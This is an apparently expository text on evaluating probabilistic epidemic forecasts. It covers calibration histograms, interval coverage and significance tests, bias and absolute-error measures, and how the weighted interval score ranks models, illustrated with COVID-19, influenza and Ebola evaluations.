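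If the histogram isn't flat, its shape suggests what is wrong. According to Gneiting and colleagues, a hump in the middle indicates distributions that are too wide, a U shape often indicates distributions that are too narrow, and a triangle indicates bias. *Graphics for Assessing Goodness of Fit* gives the same interpretation. The histogram also shows coverage. With 20 bins, the share of observations in the middle 18 is the coverage of the 90% intervals.

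For counts, the plain histogram is not flat even if the forecast is perfect. With the Poisson forecast for the small county, the PIT value can only be 0.37, 0.74, 0.92 or one of a few higher numbers, which leaves most bins empty. One solution is to draw the value at random between the forecast probability of a count below the observed one and the probability of a count at or below it. If one death occurs, the value lies between 0.37 and 0.74. The histogram is then flat on average for an ideal forecaster, but it changes each time the evaluator repeats the calculation.

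Czado, Gneiting and Held removed this randomness in 2009 by spreading each observation evenly over the whole range. With ten bins, one death in the county adds about 27% of an observation to each of the three bins between 0.4 and 0.7, and the remaining 18% or so to the bins on either side. The evaluator adds up these contributions over all the forecasts and reads the histogram as usual.

This method needs the full predictive distribution. A hub that collects quantiles can determine only which two the count fell between, so a coverage plot usually suits hub forecasts better.

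### How much coverage varies by chance

Coverage estimated from a few dozen forecasts is imprecise. If n forecasts are independent and each interval has probability p of containing the count, the standard error of the observed coverage is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50 forecasts at the 90% level, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/50) = 0.042, or about 4 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model can easily have an observed coverage of 84% or 96%.

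Wolffram adds this uncertainty to the coverage plot as a band around the diagonal. The band comes from the binomial distribution and shows how much coverage would vary by chance if the model were calibrated. A bar that does not reach the band is evidence of miscalibration.

Formal tests use the same idea. Kupiec's 1995 test, which comes from the evaluation of banks' risk models, compares the number of misses with the number that the nominal level implies. For x misses among n forecasts with nominal miss probability α, the test statistic is

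2 × [x ln((x/n)/α) + (n − x) ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − α))]

The evaluator rejects calibration at the 5% significance level if the statistic exceeds 3.84. With 50 forecasts at the 90% level, ten misses give 4.44 and nine give 2.95, and the evaluator would accept from two to nine misses. The test is lenient, since a model whose true coverage is 85% would pass about four times in five.

Christoffersen's 1998 test also examines the order of the misses. If a 90% interval misses for five consecutive weeks and then holds for 45, its overall coverage is exactly 90%, but a hospital relying on it has had five bad weeks in a row. The test compares how often misses follow a miss with how often they follow a hit. For one-week-ahead forecasts in a single place, the two frequencies should be equal, because a good forecaster learns from last week's miss before issuing the next forecast. They need not be equal at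 longer horizons, because a team that forecasts four weeks ahead issues three more forecasts before it sees the result of the first. Gneiting and colleagues explain that even an ideal forecaster's PIT values can be related when forecasts overlap in this way.

Dependence between forecasts for different places is a bigger problem, because a new variant or a reporting delay can push counts out of the intervals in many regions in the same week. If every pair of regions has the same correlation r between their hits and misses, the variance of the coverage across n regions is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the regions were independent. With 50 regions, a modest correlation of 0.2 makes the variance 10.8 times as large and raises the standard error from 4 to 14 percentage points. The 50 regions then provide about as much information as five independent ones. Gneiting and colleagues warn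 that such dependence often hinders formal tests, particularly when evaluators combine results from many locations. A coverage figure based on thousands of forecasts from a few weeks can therefore be much less certain than it looks.

### Coverage in the German and Polish hub

The German and Polish COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested these ideas on real forecasts. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) deposited the protocol for *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* on 8 October 2020, four days before the evaluation began. They chose the WIS as the primary measure, and the absolute error and the coverage of the 50% and 95% intervals as secondary measures. Thirteen teams forecast weekly cases and deaths for ten weeks, up to 19 December, as the second wave arrived and both governments changed their restrictions. The main combined forecast was a median ensemble,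 which takes the median of the teams' values at each quantile level.

Most models were overconfident. These are some of the results for German cases one week ahead:

| Model | 50% intervals that held | 95% intervals that held | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITWW, based on regional reproduction numbers | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 28,906 |
| EpiExpert, an average of human predictions | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8,781 |
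| Epi1Ger, a model of infection and recovery | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5,709 |
| Time-series baseline | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 11,014 |
| Median ensemble | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8,094 |

Ten forecasts are enough to detect large failures of calibration, but not to distinguish a model with nine hits from one with ten. If the forecasts were independent, a calibrated model would have seven or fewer hits at the 95% level about 1% of the time, so the result for ITWW is decisive and the one for EpiExpert is suspicious.

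Coverage does not measure how narrow the intervals are. In the table, the time-series baseline and Epi1Ger had the same coverage at the 95% level, but the baseline's WIS was almost twice as high. Bracher and colleagues attribute the baseline's mediocre scores to a lack of sharpness, but they think it helped the ensemble because its wide intervals offset the overconfidence of other models.

*National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022), the second evaluation, covered 12 weeks of forecasts from January to March 2021, when restrictions were more stable. The median ensemble's 95% intervals contained all 12 one-week-ahead counts of cases and of deaths in each country. Two weeks ahead, they contained 10 of 12 case counts in each country. The ensemble's 50% intervals for deaths were somewhat too wide, containing 58% to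 75% of the national counts, depending on the country and horizon.

Some teams also forecast for the 16 German states and the 16 Polish provinces. There, the ensemble's 50% intervals for deaths contained 49% to 57% of the counts, and its 95% intervals contained 93% to 95%. These figures are closer to the nominal levels and are based on far more forecasts, but the forecasts still come from only 12 weeks.

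Wolffram gives the national results for both periods together. The table shows the share of the median ensemble's 95% intervals that held.

| Horizon | Forecasts per series | Cases, Germany | Cases, Poland | Deaths, Germany | Deaths, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 22 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 100% |
| 2 weeks | 21 | 81% | 76% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 weeks | 20 | 85% | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| 4 weeks | 19 | 68% | 53% | 89% | 84% |

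Four weeks ahead, the intervals for cases contained the observed count only 13 times out of 19 in Germany and 10 times out of 19 in Poland. If the forecasts were independent, a calibrated model would have coverage as low as Germany's about once in 4,000 attempts. The forecasts overlap, which weakens the evidence, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for both countries. Coverage for deaths fell much less as the horizon lengthened. Bracher and colleagues' explanation is that deaths follow cases and hospital admissions, which forecasters can already see, whereas future cases depend on new restrictions and variants.

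Based on this table, a user could rely on the ensemble's intervals for deaths and disregard those for cases beyond the first week or two. The US hub's organisers took a similar step when they temporarily suspended their ensemble's case forecasts beyond one week. However, the table averages over different phases of the epidemic, and good overall coverage can hide poor coverage when cases are growing.

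### The objection that forecasters can game coverage

A forecaster can achieve perfect coverage without knowing anything about the epidemic. They could issue a 90% prediction interval of 0 to 1,000,000 admissions in nine weeks out of ten, and 5,000 to 5,001 in the tenth. These worthless forecasts would have exactly 90% coverage, because the observed count would always fall inside the wide interval and outside the narrow one.

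Checking more levels does not prevent this. Suppose the forecaster draws a random number between 0 and 1 each week, then submits 0 for every quantile below that level and 1,000,000 for every quantile above it. If the draw is 0.62, the 0.60 quantile is 0 and the 0.65 quantile is 1,000,000. The count is at or below the 0.65 quantile whenever the draw is less than 0.65, which happens 65% of the time. The same reasoning applies at every other level, so the coverage plot will follow the diagonal as long as some admissions occur each week.

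A subtler version requires no absurd forecasts at the start. After 30 weeks with five misses, a team can issue enormous intervals for the next 20 weeks and finish with 45 hits out of 50. The team improves its coverage by following intervals that were too narrow with intervals that are too wide. A proper score gives it no incentive to do this.

Conditional checks detect the cruder tricks. Wolffram describes one that groups the forecasts by their value and tests whether the quantile has the right coverage within each group. The random forecaster fails because the count is never at or below 0 in the weeks when it submits a quantile of 0. But this check needs many forecasts, and it does not measure how useful a forecast is. The climatological forecaster passes it without using any information about the current week.

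Coverage ignores the size of misses, even when teams are honest. If a 90% interval ends at 90 admissions, coverage treats counts of 91 and 400 alike, but the interval score adds a penalty of 20 for the first and 6,200 for the second. The forecaster with the interval from 0 to 1,000,000 also does badly on the interval score, with a score of 1,000,000 in each of those nine weeks.

These objections are decisive against ranking models by how close their coverage is to the nominal level. They matter less if coverage is a check alongside a proper score, which is how its advocates use it. Gneiting and colleagues themselves rank competing forecasts by the average CRPS, and the German and Polish hub ranked them by the WIS. The score is used to compare models, and coverage to check whether users can take a model's intervals literally. A model with poor coverage may still have the best interval score,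 and its makers can then use the coverage to see what to improve. Bracher and colleagues, for example, suggest that ITWW might benefit from widening its intervals, which were again much too narrow in the second period.

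## The view that direction and size of error need their own report: bias and median absolute error

Suppose a model's 90% intervals contained only 70% of the counts this winter. From this alone, a hospital manager can't tell whether to prepare for more admissions than forecast or fewer, or how many beds to adjust by. Bias measures the direction of the errors, and the absolute error of the median measures their size. A manager can act on "usually too low, and by about 20 beds" without knowing how the WIS works.

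Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, calculated correlations between the measures for COVID-19 forecasts that teams sent to the European hub between May and September 2021. The correlation between the WIS and the absolute error of the median was 0.99, while bias had a correlation of about 0.1 with each of them. The 0.99 is partly due to the mix of targets, since both measures are much larger for cases than for deaths. The low correlation for bias is to be expected because only bias has a sign, but it means that readers cannot infer the direction of a model's errors from its WIS.

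### Bias for counts

Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, defined the bias of a single forecast as

bias = 1 − (P(y) + P(y − 1))

where y is the observed count and P(y) is the forecast probability of y or fewer events. Since 1 − P(y) is the probability of a higher count than the observed one, and P(y − 1) is the probability of a lower count, bias is simply the probability above the observation minus the probability below it. It is 1 if the whole forecast was too high and −1 if the whole forecast was too low. Evaluators average it over many targets.

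For the small county that expects one death a week, with a Poisson distribution, the values are as follows.

| Deaths observed | Chance of this count | Probability above | Probability below | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.08 | 0.74 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.02 | 0.92 | −0.90 |

No single week gives a bias of zero, but if the forecast is correct, the expected bias over all possible counts is exactly zero. The expected bias is the chance that a count drawn at random from the forecast is larger than one drawn from the true distribution, minus the chance that it is smaller. If the two distributions are the same, these chances are equal.

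Some sources print the formula with y + 1 instead of y − 1, including the April 2026 documentation by Bosse, the 2022 paper, and the 2025 help page for scoringutils' *bias_sample*, which cites Funk and colleagues as its source. With y + 1, a perfect forecast for the small county would have an average bias of −0.52, which looks like severe underprediction. The mistake matters less for larger counts, and the average would be about −0.02 for a negative binomial distribution with mean 60 and size 4. The mistake seems to be only in the documentation, because the code in *metrics sample* uses y − 1. The package's scores are therefore right, but an evaluator who programs the printed formula will get wrong ones.

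For continuous quantities, the formula becomes 1 − 2F(y), where F(y) is the forecast probability of a value up to y. According to the change log on R-universe, ties between simulated values and the observation could produce incorrect values in the package before version 2.2.0, released in April 2026. The package now counts half of the tied values as lower than the observation, which gives the same result as the formula for counts.

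### Bias for quantile forecasts

Hubs that collect quantiles can only approximate P(y), so the software uses the level of a submitted quantile instead. If the count is below the median, bias is 1 − 2 × the highest level whose quantile is at or below the count. If the count is above the median, bias is 1 − 2 × the lowest level whose quantile is at or above the count. The code in *R/metrics-quantile.R* sets bias to 0 if the count equals the median, to 1 if the count is below every quantile and to −1 if the count is above every quantile. Positive values again mean that the forecast was too high.

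The forecast with a median of 60, a 50% interval from 50 to 72 and a 90% interval from 40 to 90 gives these values:

| Admissions observed | Level used | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | none, below all quantiles | 1 |
| 45 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 55 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 60 | the median | 0 |
| 61 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 80 | 0.95 | −0.9 |
| 100 | none, above all quantiles | −1 |

A single admission moves the bias from 0 to −0.5, because the forecast has no quantile between the median and the 0.75 level. A count just above the median would give −0.1 with the 23 levels that the US hub used for deaths, and −0.5 with the seven levels it used for cases. These jumps mostly cancel when evaluators average over many targets, but not entirely for small counts, where several quantiles are the same whole number. The perfect forecast for the small county has an average bias of −0.06 when a hub stores it as 23 quantiles.

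### The Ebola evaluation

Funk and colleagues introduced the measure for counts to evaluate their own forecasts of Ebola in the Western Area of Sierra Leone, where their model had informed hospital bed planning. They published weekly forecasts on a website from 28 November 2014. Most forecasts made during the West African epidemic turned out too high. One projection from summer 2014 was for up to 1.4 million cases by early 2015 if nothing changed, but the epidemic ended with almost 30,000.

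The evaluation covered 27 weeks. Forecasts began in the third week, giving 24 forecasts one week ahead and 22 three weeks ahead. The model simulated people moving through the stages of infection, with a transmission rate that drifted randomly. The team tested 16 ways of projecting it forward, which differed, for example, in whether the transmission rate stayed fixed and whether the projection included random variation. The team compared the best-calibrated version with three simpler models: a time-series model, an infection model with a constant transmission rate, and a model that predicted no change in weekly cases.

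| Model | Bias, 1 week | Bias, 3 weeks | Mean absolute error, 1 week | Mean absolute error, 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-calibrated version | 0.13 | 0.30 | 42 | 93 |
| Time series | −0.17 | −0.17 | 43 | 73 |
| Constant transmission | 0.24 | 0.45 | 130 | 210 |
| No change | −0.02 | −0.06 | 47 | 71 |

The team's model tended to predict too many cases, and more so at longer horizons, with a bias of 0.44 five weeks ahead. Funk and colleagues give two reasons. The model used the logarithm of the transmission rate, which allowed very high values. It also projected no decline in transmission, although the number of people each patient infected fell from about 2.9 in August to 0.3 in early February. The second reason suggests a specific improvement to the model that an average error of 93 cases alone would not have suggested.

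Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show some average bias by chance. When counts are large, the bias of each of its forecasts is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation is 0.58. The average bias over 24 independent forecasts then has a standard error of 0.58/√24, or about 0.12. The bias of 0.13 one week ahead is therefore no evidence of systematic bias. The 0.30 at three weeks is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, and the 0.44 at five weeks is about 3.4. Forecasts at these horizons overlap, so the true uncertainty is larger, but the steady rise with the horizon is consistent with the model having missed the decline in transmission.

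The study also illustrates why the direction and size of error are not enough to judge a forecast. The no-change model had almost no bias and, three weeks ahead, the smallest errors, but its intervals were too narrow, and the calibration test gave evidence of miscalibration even one week ahead. Funk and colleagues found no evidence of miscalibration in the best version of their own model up to two weeks ahead. This comparison slightly favours their model, because they picked that version from 16 using the same data, and the version they had published during the epidemic was miscalibrated at every horizon. They concluded that choosing between the best calibrated, the sharpest and the least biased forecast is not straightforward. They recommended using only models that pass a calibration check, then choosing among these with a proper score.

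### Why a bias near zero can mislead

Bias ignores the size of an error, so in the example forecast, 100 admissions and 400 admissions both give a bias of −1. In the Ebola results, the constant-transmission model had a bias of 0.24 and an average error of 130 cases one week ahead. Three weeks ahead, the team's own model had a higher bias, 0.30, but a smaller average error, 93 cases.

The paper reports the bias of the team's model as percentages, up to "44% (5 weeks) overestimation". This means that, on average, the forecasts gave 44 percentage points more probability to counts above the observed one than to counts below it. A reader could easily take it to mean that the forecasts were 44% too high.

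Bias also depends on the width of the intervals. Suppose two teams both forecast a median of 60 and the hospitals admit 80 patients, so both medians are 20 too low. If the first team's highest quantile is 70, its bias is −1. If the second team's 50% interval runs from 30 to 100, with no other quantile between the median and 100, its bias is −0.5. A team whose forecasts are always too low can therefore bring its bias closer to zero by widening its intervals, without changing the median.

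Opposite errors can cancel too. Many models react late to turning points, so they predict too few admissions while an epidemic grows and too many after its peak. A model with a bias of −0.8 in ten weeks of growth and 0.8 in ten weeks of decline has an average bias of zero, although its forecasts misled the hospital in all 20 weeks. Such cancellation may explain the no-change model's good result for Ebola. A forecast of no change is too low when cases are rising and too high when they are falling, and the evaluation included both periods. Averaging bias separately for growth and decline, or plotting it week by week, would show the pattern.

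### Signed errors and the penalties in the WIS

The mean signed error is the average of forecast minus observation, measured in beds, and it shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Weather forecasters use it widely. Positive values mean that forecasts are too high on average, the same convention as in EUMeTrain's training page *Linear bias*. Opposite errors also cancel in this measure, so it can be near zero even when there are large errors in both directions, as *Additive and multiplicative bias* in the guide to the scores software warns.

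The two measures can also have opposite signs. If a model predicts 5 admissions too many in each of nine weeks and 100 too few in the tenth, its mean signed error is −5.5, but its bias will usually be positive. Both matter to the hospital, which had a few spare beds in most weeks and a serious shortage in one.

A harder problem is that the signed errors of a correct median need not average zero. The negative binomial distribution with mean 60 and size 4 has a median of 55. A forecaster who knows this distribution and reports its median will be 5 admissions too low on average, because occasional very high counts pull the mean above the median. An evaluator who treats the −5 as a fault and asks for higher forecasts would make the median wrong.

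The overprediction and underprediction parts of the WIS have the same difficulty. They are measured in admissions, like the signed error, but they do not cancel because an evaluator reports them separately. However, Bosse and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated forecast can have different amounts of each, so a large underprediction penalty does not prove that a model habitually predicts too low. With the distribution above, the average distance by which counts exceed the median is 5 admissions more than the average distance by which they fall short of it. Bias has an advantage here because its expected value for a correct forecast is known to be zero. Bosse and colleagues say the choice depends on the application. A team looking for a systematic fault would start with bias, and a manager estimating the cost of empty and missing beds would need the amounts of overprediction and underprediction.

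### Two measures with the same abbreviation

The absolute error of the median is calculated for a single target as |m − y|, where m is the predictive median and y is the observed count. Authors may use MAE for either the mean or the median of these errors over many targets. The documentation for sktime's *median_absolute_error* uses MdAE for the median, which avoids the confusion.

The mean and median absolute error can differ greatly. If a model's errors in five weeks are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 400 admissions, the mean absolute error is 404/5 = 80.8 and the median absolute error is 1. A second model that is wrong by 5 admissions every week scores 5 on both measures, so the first model is better on the median but worse on the mean. A reader who sees only "MAE" in a table cannot tell which measure was used. The figures in the Ebola study are means, because Funk and colleagues calculated the error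 of each week's median forecast and then averaged over the weeks.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) has a similar name to the median absolute error, but it is the typical distance of a forecast's simulated outcomes from the forecast's own median. Funk and colleagues used it to measure sharpness. It is calculated without the observed counts, so it does not measure accuracy.

### Which single number each measure rewards

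Mean absolute error rewards forecasters for reporting their median, because the absolute error is the quantile score at the 0.5 level. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *The median minimizes the mean absolute error* proves this for continuous quantities. Mean squared error rewards forecasters for reporting their mean instead.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed the effect of ignoring this with a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A "statistician" knew the true distribution for each day and reported its mean, while a "pessimist" reported 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The statistician could have reduced the error to 0.86 by reporting the median of the same distributions, which was less than half the mean. By squared error, the statistician did much better than the pessimist, with 5.07 against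 7.61.

Gneiting proposes telling forecasters in advance which measure will apply, or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the median, and using a measure that suits it. Forecast hubs do the second when they ask for the 0.5 quantile (the median), for which the mean absolute error is suitable. The review *Operational Research* (2023) cites work by Kolassa that goes further, concluding that it makes little sense to judge one point forecast by several error measures, since each is lowest for a different forecast. Held and Meyer note that the mean absolute percentage error, common in influenza forecasting, suits neither the mean nor the median.

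To minimise the median absolute error, a forecaster should instead report the middle of the shortest range that contains half the probability. The median error is at most 20 admissions, for example, when at least half the counts fall within 20 of the reported number. Similarly, in the robust method of *Least Median of Squares Regression*, fitting a line by minimising the median squared error amounts to finding the narrowest strip that covers half the observations. Gneiting describes a closely related case, in which a forecast counts as right if it is within a fixed distance of the outcome. The best report is then the middle of the most probable range twice that distance wide.

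For counts that are skewed to the right, the shortest range lies where the probability is densest, so its middle is usually below the median. A very uncertain forecast shows this well. A negative binomial distribution with mean 60 and size 1 has a median of 41, and its shortest range with half the probability runs from 0 to 41. If the distribution is correct, the long-run errors are:

| Number reported | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Median absolute error |
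|---|---|---|---|
| 60, the mean | 60.5 | 44.5 | 38 |
| 41, the median | 63.4 | 41.9 | 29 |
| 20, near the middle of the shortest range | 72.5 | 46.2 | 21 |

A different number scores best in each column, although all three come from the same correct distribution. A team that knows it will be ranked by median absolute error does best by telling the hospital to expect 20 admissions, even though there is about a 70% chance of more.

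This incentive is weaker when the distribution is less skewed. With mean 60 and size 4, the median is 55 and the middle of the shortest range is about 47. The median absolute error is 19 admissions for either report, so a forecaster would gain almost nothing by reporting the lower number.

The measure also gives teams little reason to improve their forecasts for difficult weeks. If 60% of the weeks in an evaluation are quiet and a model does well in all of them, its median absolute error will be small however badly it forecasts the other 40%. In an epidemic, those are likely to be the weeks of rapid growth and the peak, when hospitals most need a forecast.

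### When the median of the errors is useful

The median's insensitivity to large errors also helps when those errors come from faulty data. If a health department adds a backlog of 400 old deaths to one week's count, every model will miss that week by about 400. In a short evaluation, the mean absolute error will then mostly reflect the backlog, while the median absolute error will still describe the ordinary weeks. *Least Median of Squares Regression* shows that a median-based method can withstand errors in nearly half of the data. If evaluators can identify the faulty week, however, it is better to correct or exclude it for all models, because they can then use the mean, which still reflects the other large errors.

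The median absolute error is also easy to explain. A manager can directly use the statement "In half of the weeks, the forecast was within 12 admissions." A mean absolute error of 30 is harder to interpret, because it might come from an error of 30 every week or from one very large error. But the manager also needs to know how large the errors were in the other half of the weeks. An evaluator could add that the error was below 45 admissions in nine weeks out of ten and reached 400 in the worst week, which would show how much spare capacity the hospital needs when the forecast fails.

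## Why the measures rank models differently, and which should prevail

The model with the smallest errors may have the least reliable intervals, and a model whose intervals contain the observed count as often as they should may still have a poor interval score. An invented example shows why, using figures that a reader can check by hand.

### Four models over ten weeks

Suppose a hospital admits 80, 88, 92, 96, 99, 101, 104, 108, 112 and 120 patients in ten weeks, an average of 100. Four models forecast a median and an 80% interval for each week. Models A, B and C each repeat a single forecast every week. Model D puts its median halfway between 100 and that week's actual count, so it represents a team that can foresee half of each week's departure from the average.

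| Model | Median | 80% interval | Mean interval score | Coverage | Bias | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 85 to 115 | 40 | 80% | 0 | 9 |
| B | 100 | 75 to 125 | 50 | 100% | 0 | 9 |
| C | 106 | 90 to 122 | 44 | 80% | +0.36 | 10.4 |
| D | halfway between 100 and the count | median ± 3 | 28 | 40% | 0 | 4.5 |

For an 80% interval, each admission by which the observed count falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 10 admissions of width. Model A's intervals are 30 admissions wide, and its two misses, by 5 admissions each, add an average of 10 per forecast to its score.

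A and B have the same median, so their bias and absolute error are the same. B never misses, so it avoids the 10 points in penalties that A gets, but its intervals are 20 wider. A and C have the same coverage, but both counts that C misses fall below its interval, by 10 and by 2. C's median is also above seven of the ten counts, which explains its positive bias and larger error.

The order of B and C depends on the measure. C has the better interval score and coverage, while B has the smaller bias and median absolute error. The score of a single interval does not depend on the median. Adding the median to calculate the weighted interval score (WIS) puts B narrowly ahead, at 6.33 to C's 6.40. The two scores rank B and C differently even though both are proper.

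D has the best interval score and half the absolute error of A, although its intervals contain only four of the ten counts. Coverage doesn't reflect that D's misses are small, at most 7 admissions, or that its intervals are only 6 wide.

D's low coverage is still useful information. If the team widens the intervals to 6 admissions on either side of the median, they contain eight of the ten counts and the mean score falls from 28 to 20. An evaluator who looked only at the ranking would have had no reason to suggest widening them, because D was already first.

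The connection between coverage and the possible improvement is general. Moving both ends of an interval outwards by one admission adds 2 to its width and takes 2/α off the penalty for each count that it misses. The mean score therefore changes by about

2 − (2/α) × (share of counts outside the interval)

Widening 80% intervals by the same small amount at both ends improves the average interval score whenever more than 20% of the counts fall outside them. Coverage below the nominal level therefore indicates that wider intervals would have scored better, and coverage above it indicates that narrower ones would have scored at least as well. Bias similarly helps show whether the intervals should have been higher or lower.

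Such corrections also show how much the models really differ. Narrowing B's interval to run from 80 to 120 lowers B's score to 40, and moving C's forecast down by 6 lowers C's score to 40. Both then match A, because none of the three contains any information about the particular week, while D, which does, scores 20. These corrections use hindsight, however, and a real team would have to estimate them from earlier weeks and would usually gain less.

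### Conflicts in influenza forecasts

For example, WIS and coverage rank the influenza models KCDE and SARIMA differently. KCDE had the better WIS, but the coverage of SARIMA's 80% intervals was closer to the nominal level. In Bracher and colleagues' histograms of the probability integral transform, hardly any observations fell in the lowest or highest tenth of KCDE's distributions, where a calibrated model would have had a fifth of them. KCDE's forecasts were more informative than SARIMA's but too spread out, so narrower 80% intervals would probably have increased its lead in WIS.

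Bracher and colleagues then compared 26 models from the same season on six measures: the logarithmic score, a more tolerant version of it, the CRPS, the WIS, the score of a single 80% interval and the absolute error of the median. They averaged each measure over weeks, places and horizons of one to four weeks. The same three models came top on all six measures. Further down the rankings, the WIS and the absolute error agreed more closely with each other than with the logarithmic score.

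Two models, FluOutlook_Mech and its variant FluOutlook_MechAug, caused part of the disagreement. Their central forecasts were fairly accurate, so they did comparatively well on five of the measures. But their distributions were too narrow, with very little probability on extreme values, which made their logarithmic scores exceptionally poor. A few outcomes to which a model gave almost no probability can make its average logarithmic score very poor, whereas the WIS increases only in proportion to the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

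A single forecast is enough to produce the same conflict. Bracher and colleagues compare two negative binomial distributions for a count that turns out to be 190:

| Forecast | Mean | Size | 0.95 quantile | Probability of exactly 190 | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 60 | 4 | 118 | about 1 in 12,000 | 103.9 |
| G | 80 | 10 | 128 | about 1 in 16,000 | 87.8 |

F has the better logarithmic score because its heavier tail gives 190 a slightly higher probability. G has the better WIS because its quantiles are generally closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 0.95 quantile would have been 72 beds short with F and 62 short with G, so G was the more useful forecast for that purpose.

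Bracher and colleagues cite Winkler's argument that scores like the logarithmic score may be better suited to statistical inference, while scores that account for the distance between forecast and outcome are reasonable for many decisions. They add that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate if a single very wrong forecast would do serious harm.

### Different faults in different targets: the UK in 2020

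Real forecasts can be well calibrated and biased at the same time. *Short-term forecasts to inform the response to the Covid-19 epidemic* (Funk, Abbott and colleagues, late 2020) evaluated forecasts that six groups produced for the UK government between 24 March and 14 July 2020. The groups' 11 models made 71,887 daily predictions for the four nations and the English health regions. The paper reports the WIS, the coverage of the 50% and 90% intervals, sharpness, bias and the mean absolute error of the median.

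There were four final targets, and no model was clearly best across them. The team also combined the models into ensembles, whose WIS was as good as or better than that of the best individual model for each target. The ensembles had different faults depending on what they predicted:

| Target | Coverage one and two weeks ahead | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per day | Close to the nominal levels | Small |
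| New and newly confirmed hospital patients | Close to the nominal levels | Too high |
| All hospital beds occupied | Less well calibrated | Small |
| Intensive care beds occupied | Least well calibrated | Too high |

All four combinations of good or poor coverage with small or large bias occur here, so neither measure can replace the other. For new patients, the intervals contained the observed count about as often as they should, but the forecasts tended to be too high. A planner who saw only the coverage would have had no reason to lower them. For total beds, the widths of the intervals needed more attention than their centres.

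Funk and colleagues also tested whether it helps to optimise the WIS directly. They compared an ensemble that weighted all the models equally with ensembles whose weights would have minimised the one-week-ahead WIS of past forecasts. Most of the many optimised versions they tried did worse than the equally weighted ensemble on both the WIS and the absolute error. Only the best versions did better, and their advantage is partly due to being selected after the results were known. The optimised weights also fluctuated widely from one date to the next.

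Funk and colleagues suggest that past performance was a weak guide to future performance because the models and data changed. Data sources and definitions changed several times during the evaluation. In a revised version from December 2020, Funk and colleagues left out sources that had not existed when the teams made their forecasts.

### Recent comparisons that report several measures

*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* reports all the figures needed to see such conflicts in detail. It compares a neural network trained to follow the equations of an epidemic model with a mechanistic model that simulates the same equations with random variation. Both forecast two simulated epidemics and the deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave, one to four weeks ahead. The table gives errors and WIS relative to a simple baseline model, so values below 1 are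 better than the baseline.

| Epidemic | Model | Mean absolute error | WIS | 50% intervals that held | 90% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, slower | Neural network | 0.23 | 0.22 | 34% | 55% |
| | Mechanistic | 0.19 | 0.19 | 81% | 100% |
| | Baseline | 1 | 1 | 33% | 58% |
| Simulated, faster | Neural network | 0.13 | 0.13 | 21% | 32% |
| | Mechanistic | 0.09 | 0.09 | 96% | 100% |
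| | Baseline | 1 | 1 | 41% | 59% |
| London deaths | Neural network | 2.53 | 2.63 | 8% | 39% |
| | Mechanistic | 3.58 | 3.88 | 18% | 44% |
| | Baseline | 1 | 1 | 62% | 79% |

The relative WIS is almost the same as the relative absolute error in every row, while the coverage of the 90% intervals ranges from 32% to 100%. In these comparisons, the WIS therefore adds very little to the ranking by absolute error, and a model that wins on both has not achieved two independent successes.

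Coverage alone does not rank the models consistently. In the slower simulated epidemic, the neural network's coverage was closer to the nominal level for the 50% intervals, but the mechanistic model's coverage was closer for the 90% intervals. In the faster epidemic, the baseline had the best coverage at the 50% level, although its errors were about eight times as large as the neural network's and eleven times as large as the mechanistic model's.

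In London the measures seem to conflict, since the neural network had the better WIS and the mechanistic model the better coverage. But with only 66 forecasts, the mechanistic model's lead in coverage at the 90% level was 29 hits to 26. That lead also depended on how the models used past data. When both used only the last five weeks, the neural network's coverage rose to 38% and 62%, above the mechanistic model's, and its error-based scores improved by 5–16%. For a user, it matters more that the baseline did better than both models on every measure.

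The neural network's intervals were too narrow partly because they reflected only uncertainty about the epidemic's parameters. A similar cause may have affected the results in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (Karami, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The study fitted the same kinds of epidemic model by two methods, using simulated outbreaks and historical data on plague, influenza and COVID-19. The frequentist method finds the best-fitting parameters, then repeats the fit on artificially varied data to estimate the uncertainty. The Bayesian method combines the data with prior beliefs about the parameters.

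The frequentist forecasts often had the lower absolute error and WIS, while the Bayesian ones generally represented uncertainty better. Karami and colleagues describe frequentist intervals produced by solving the equations again with each set of estimated parameters. This leaves out the random variation of individual counts, which would make the intervals too narrow. Forecasts with this fault can still have a lower WIS, because the score also reflects the accuracy of the median.

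The WIS can also improve without much improvement in the central forecast. Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, combined ten models for three US waves and adjusted their weights according to recent performance. The adaptive ensembles improved the WIS more clearly than the root mean squared error, and in several settings they also improved coverage. On average, however, their 95% intervals still contained the observed value less than 95% of the time. An evaluator who reported only the WIS would have missed this remaining overconfidence.

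### Ranking by a proper score and diagnosing with the rest

One way to resolve these conflicts is to rank models by a proper score chosen in advance and use the other measures to explain the ranking. The four-model example supports this approach. D has the best interval score, and its coverage shows how to improve it, while C's bias shows how to improve C. Coverage and bias then no longer conflict with the score, because they indicate changes that would lower it.

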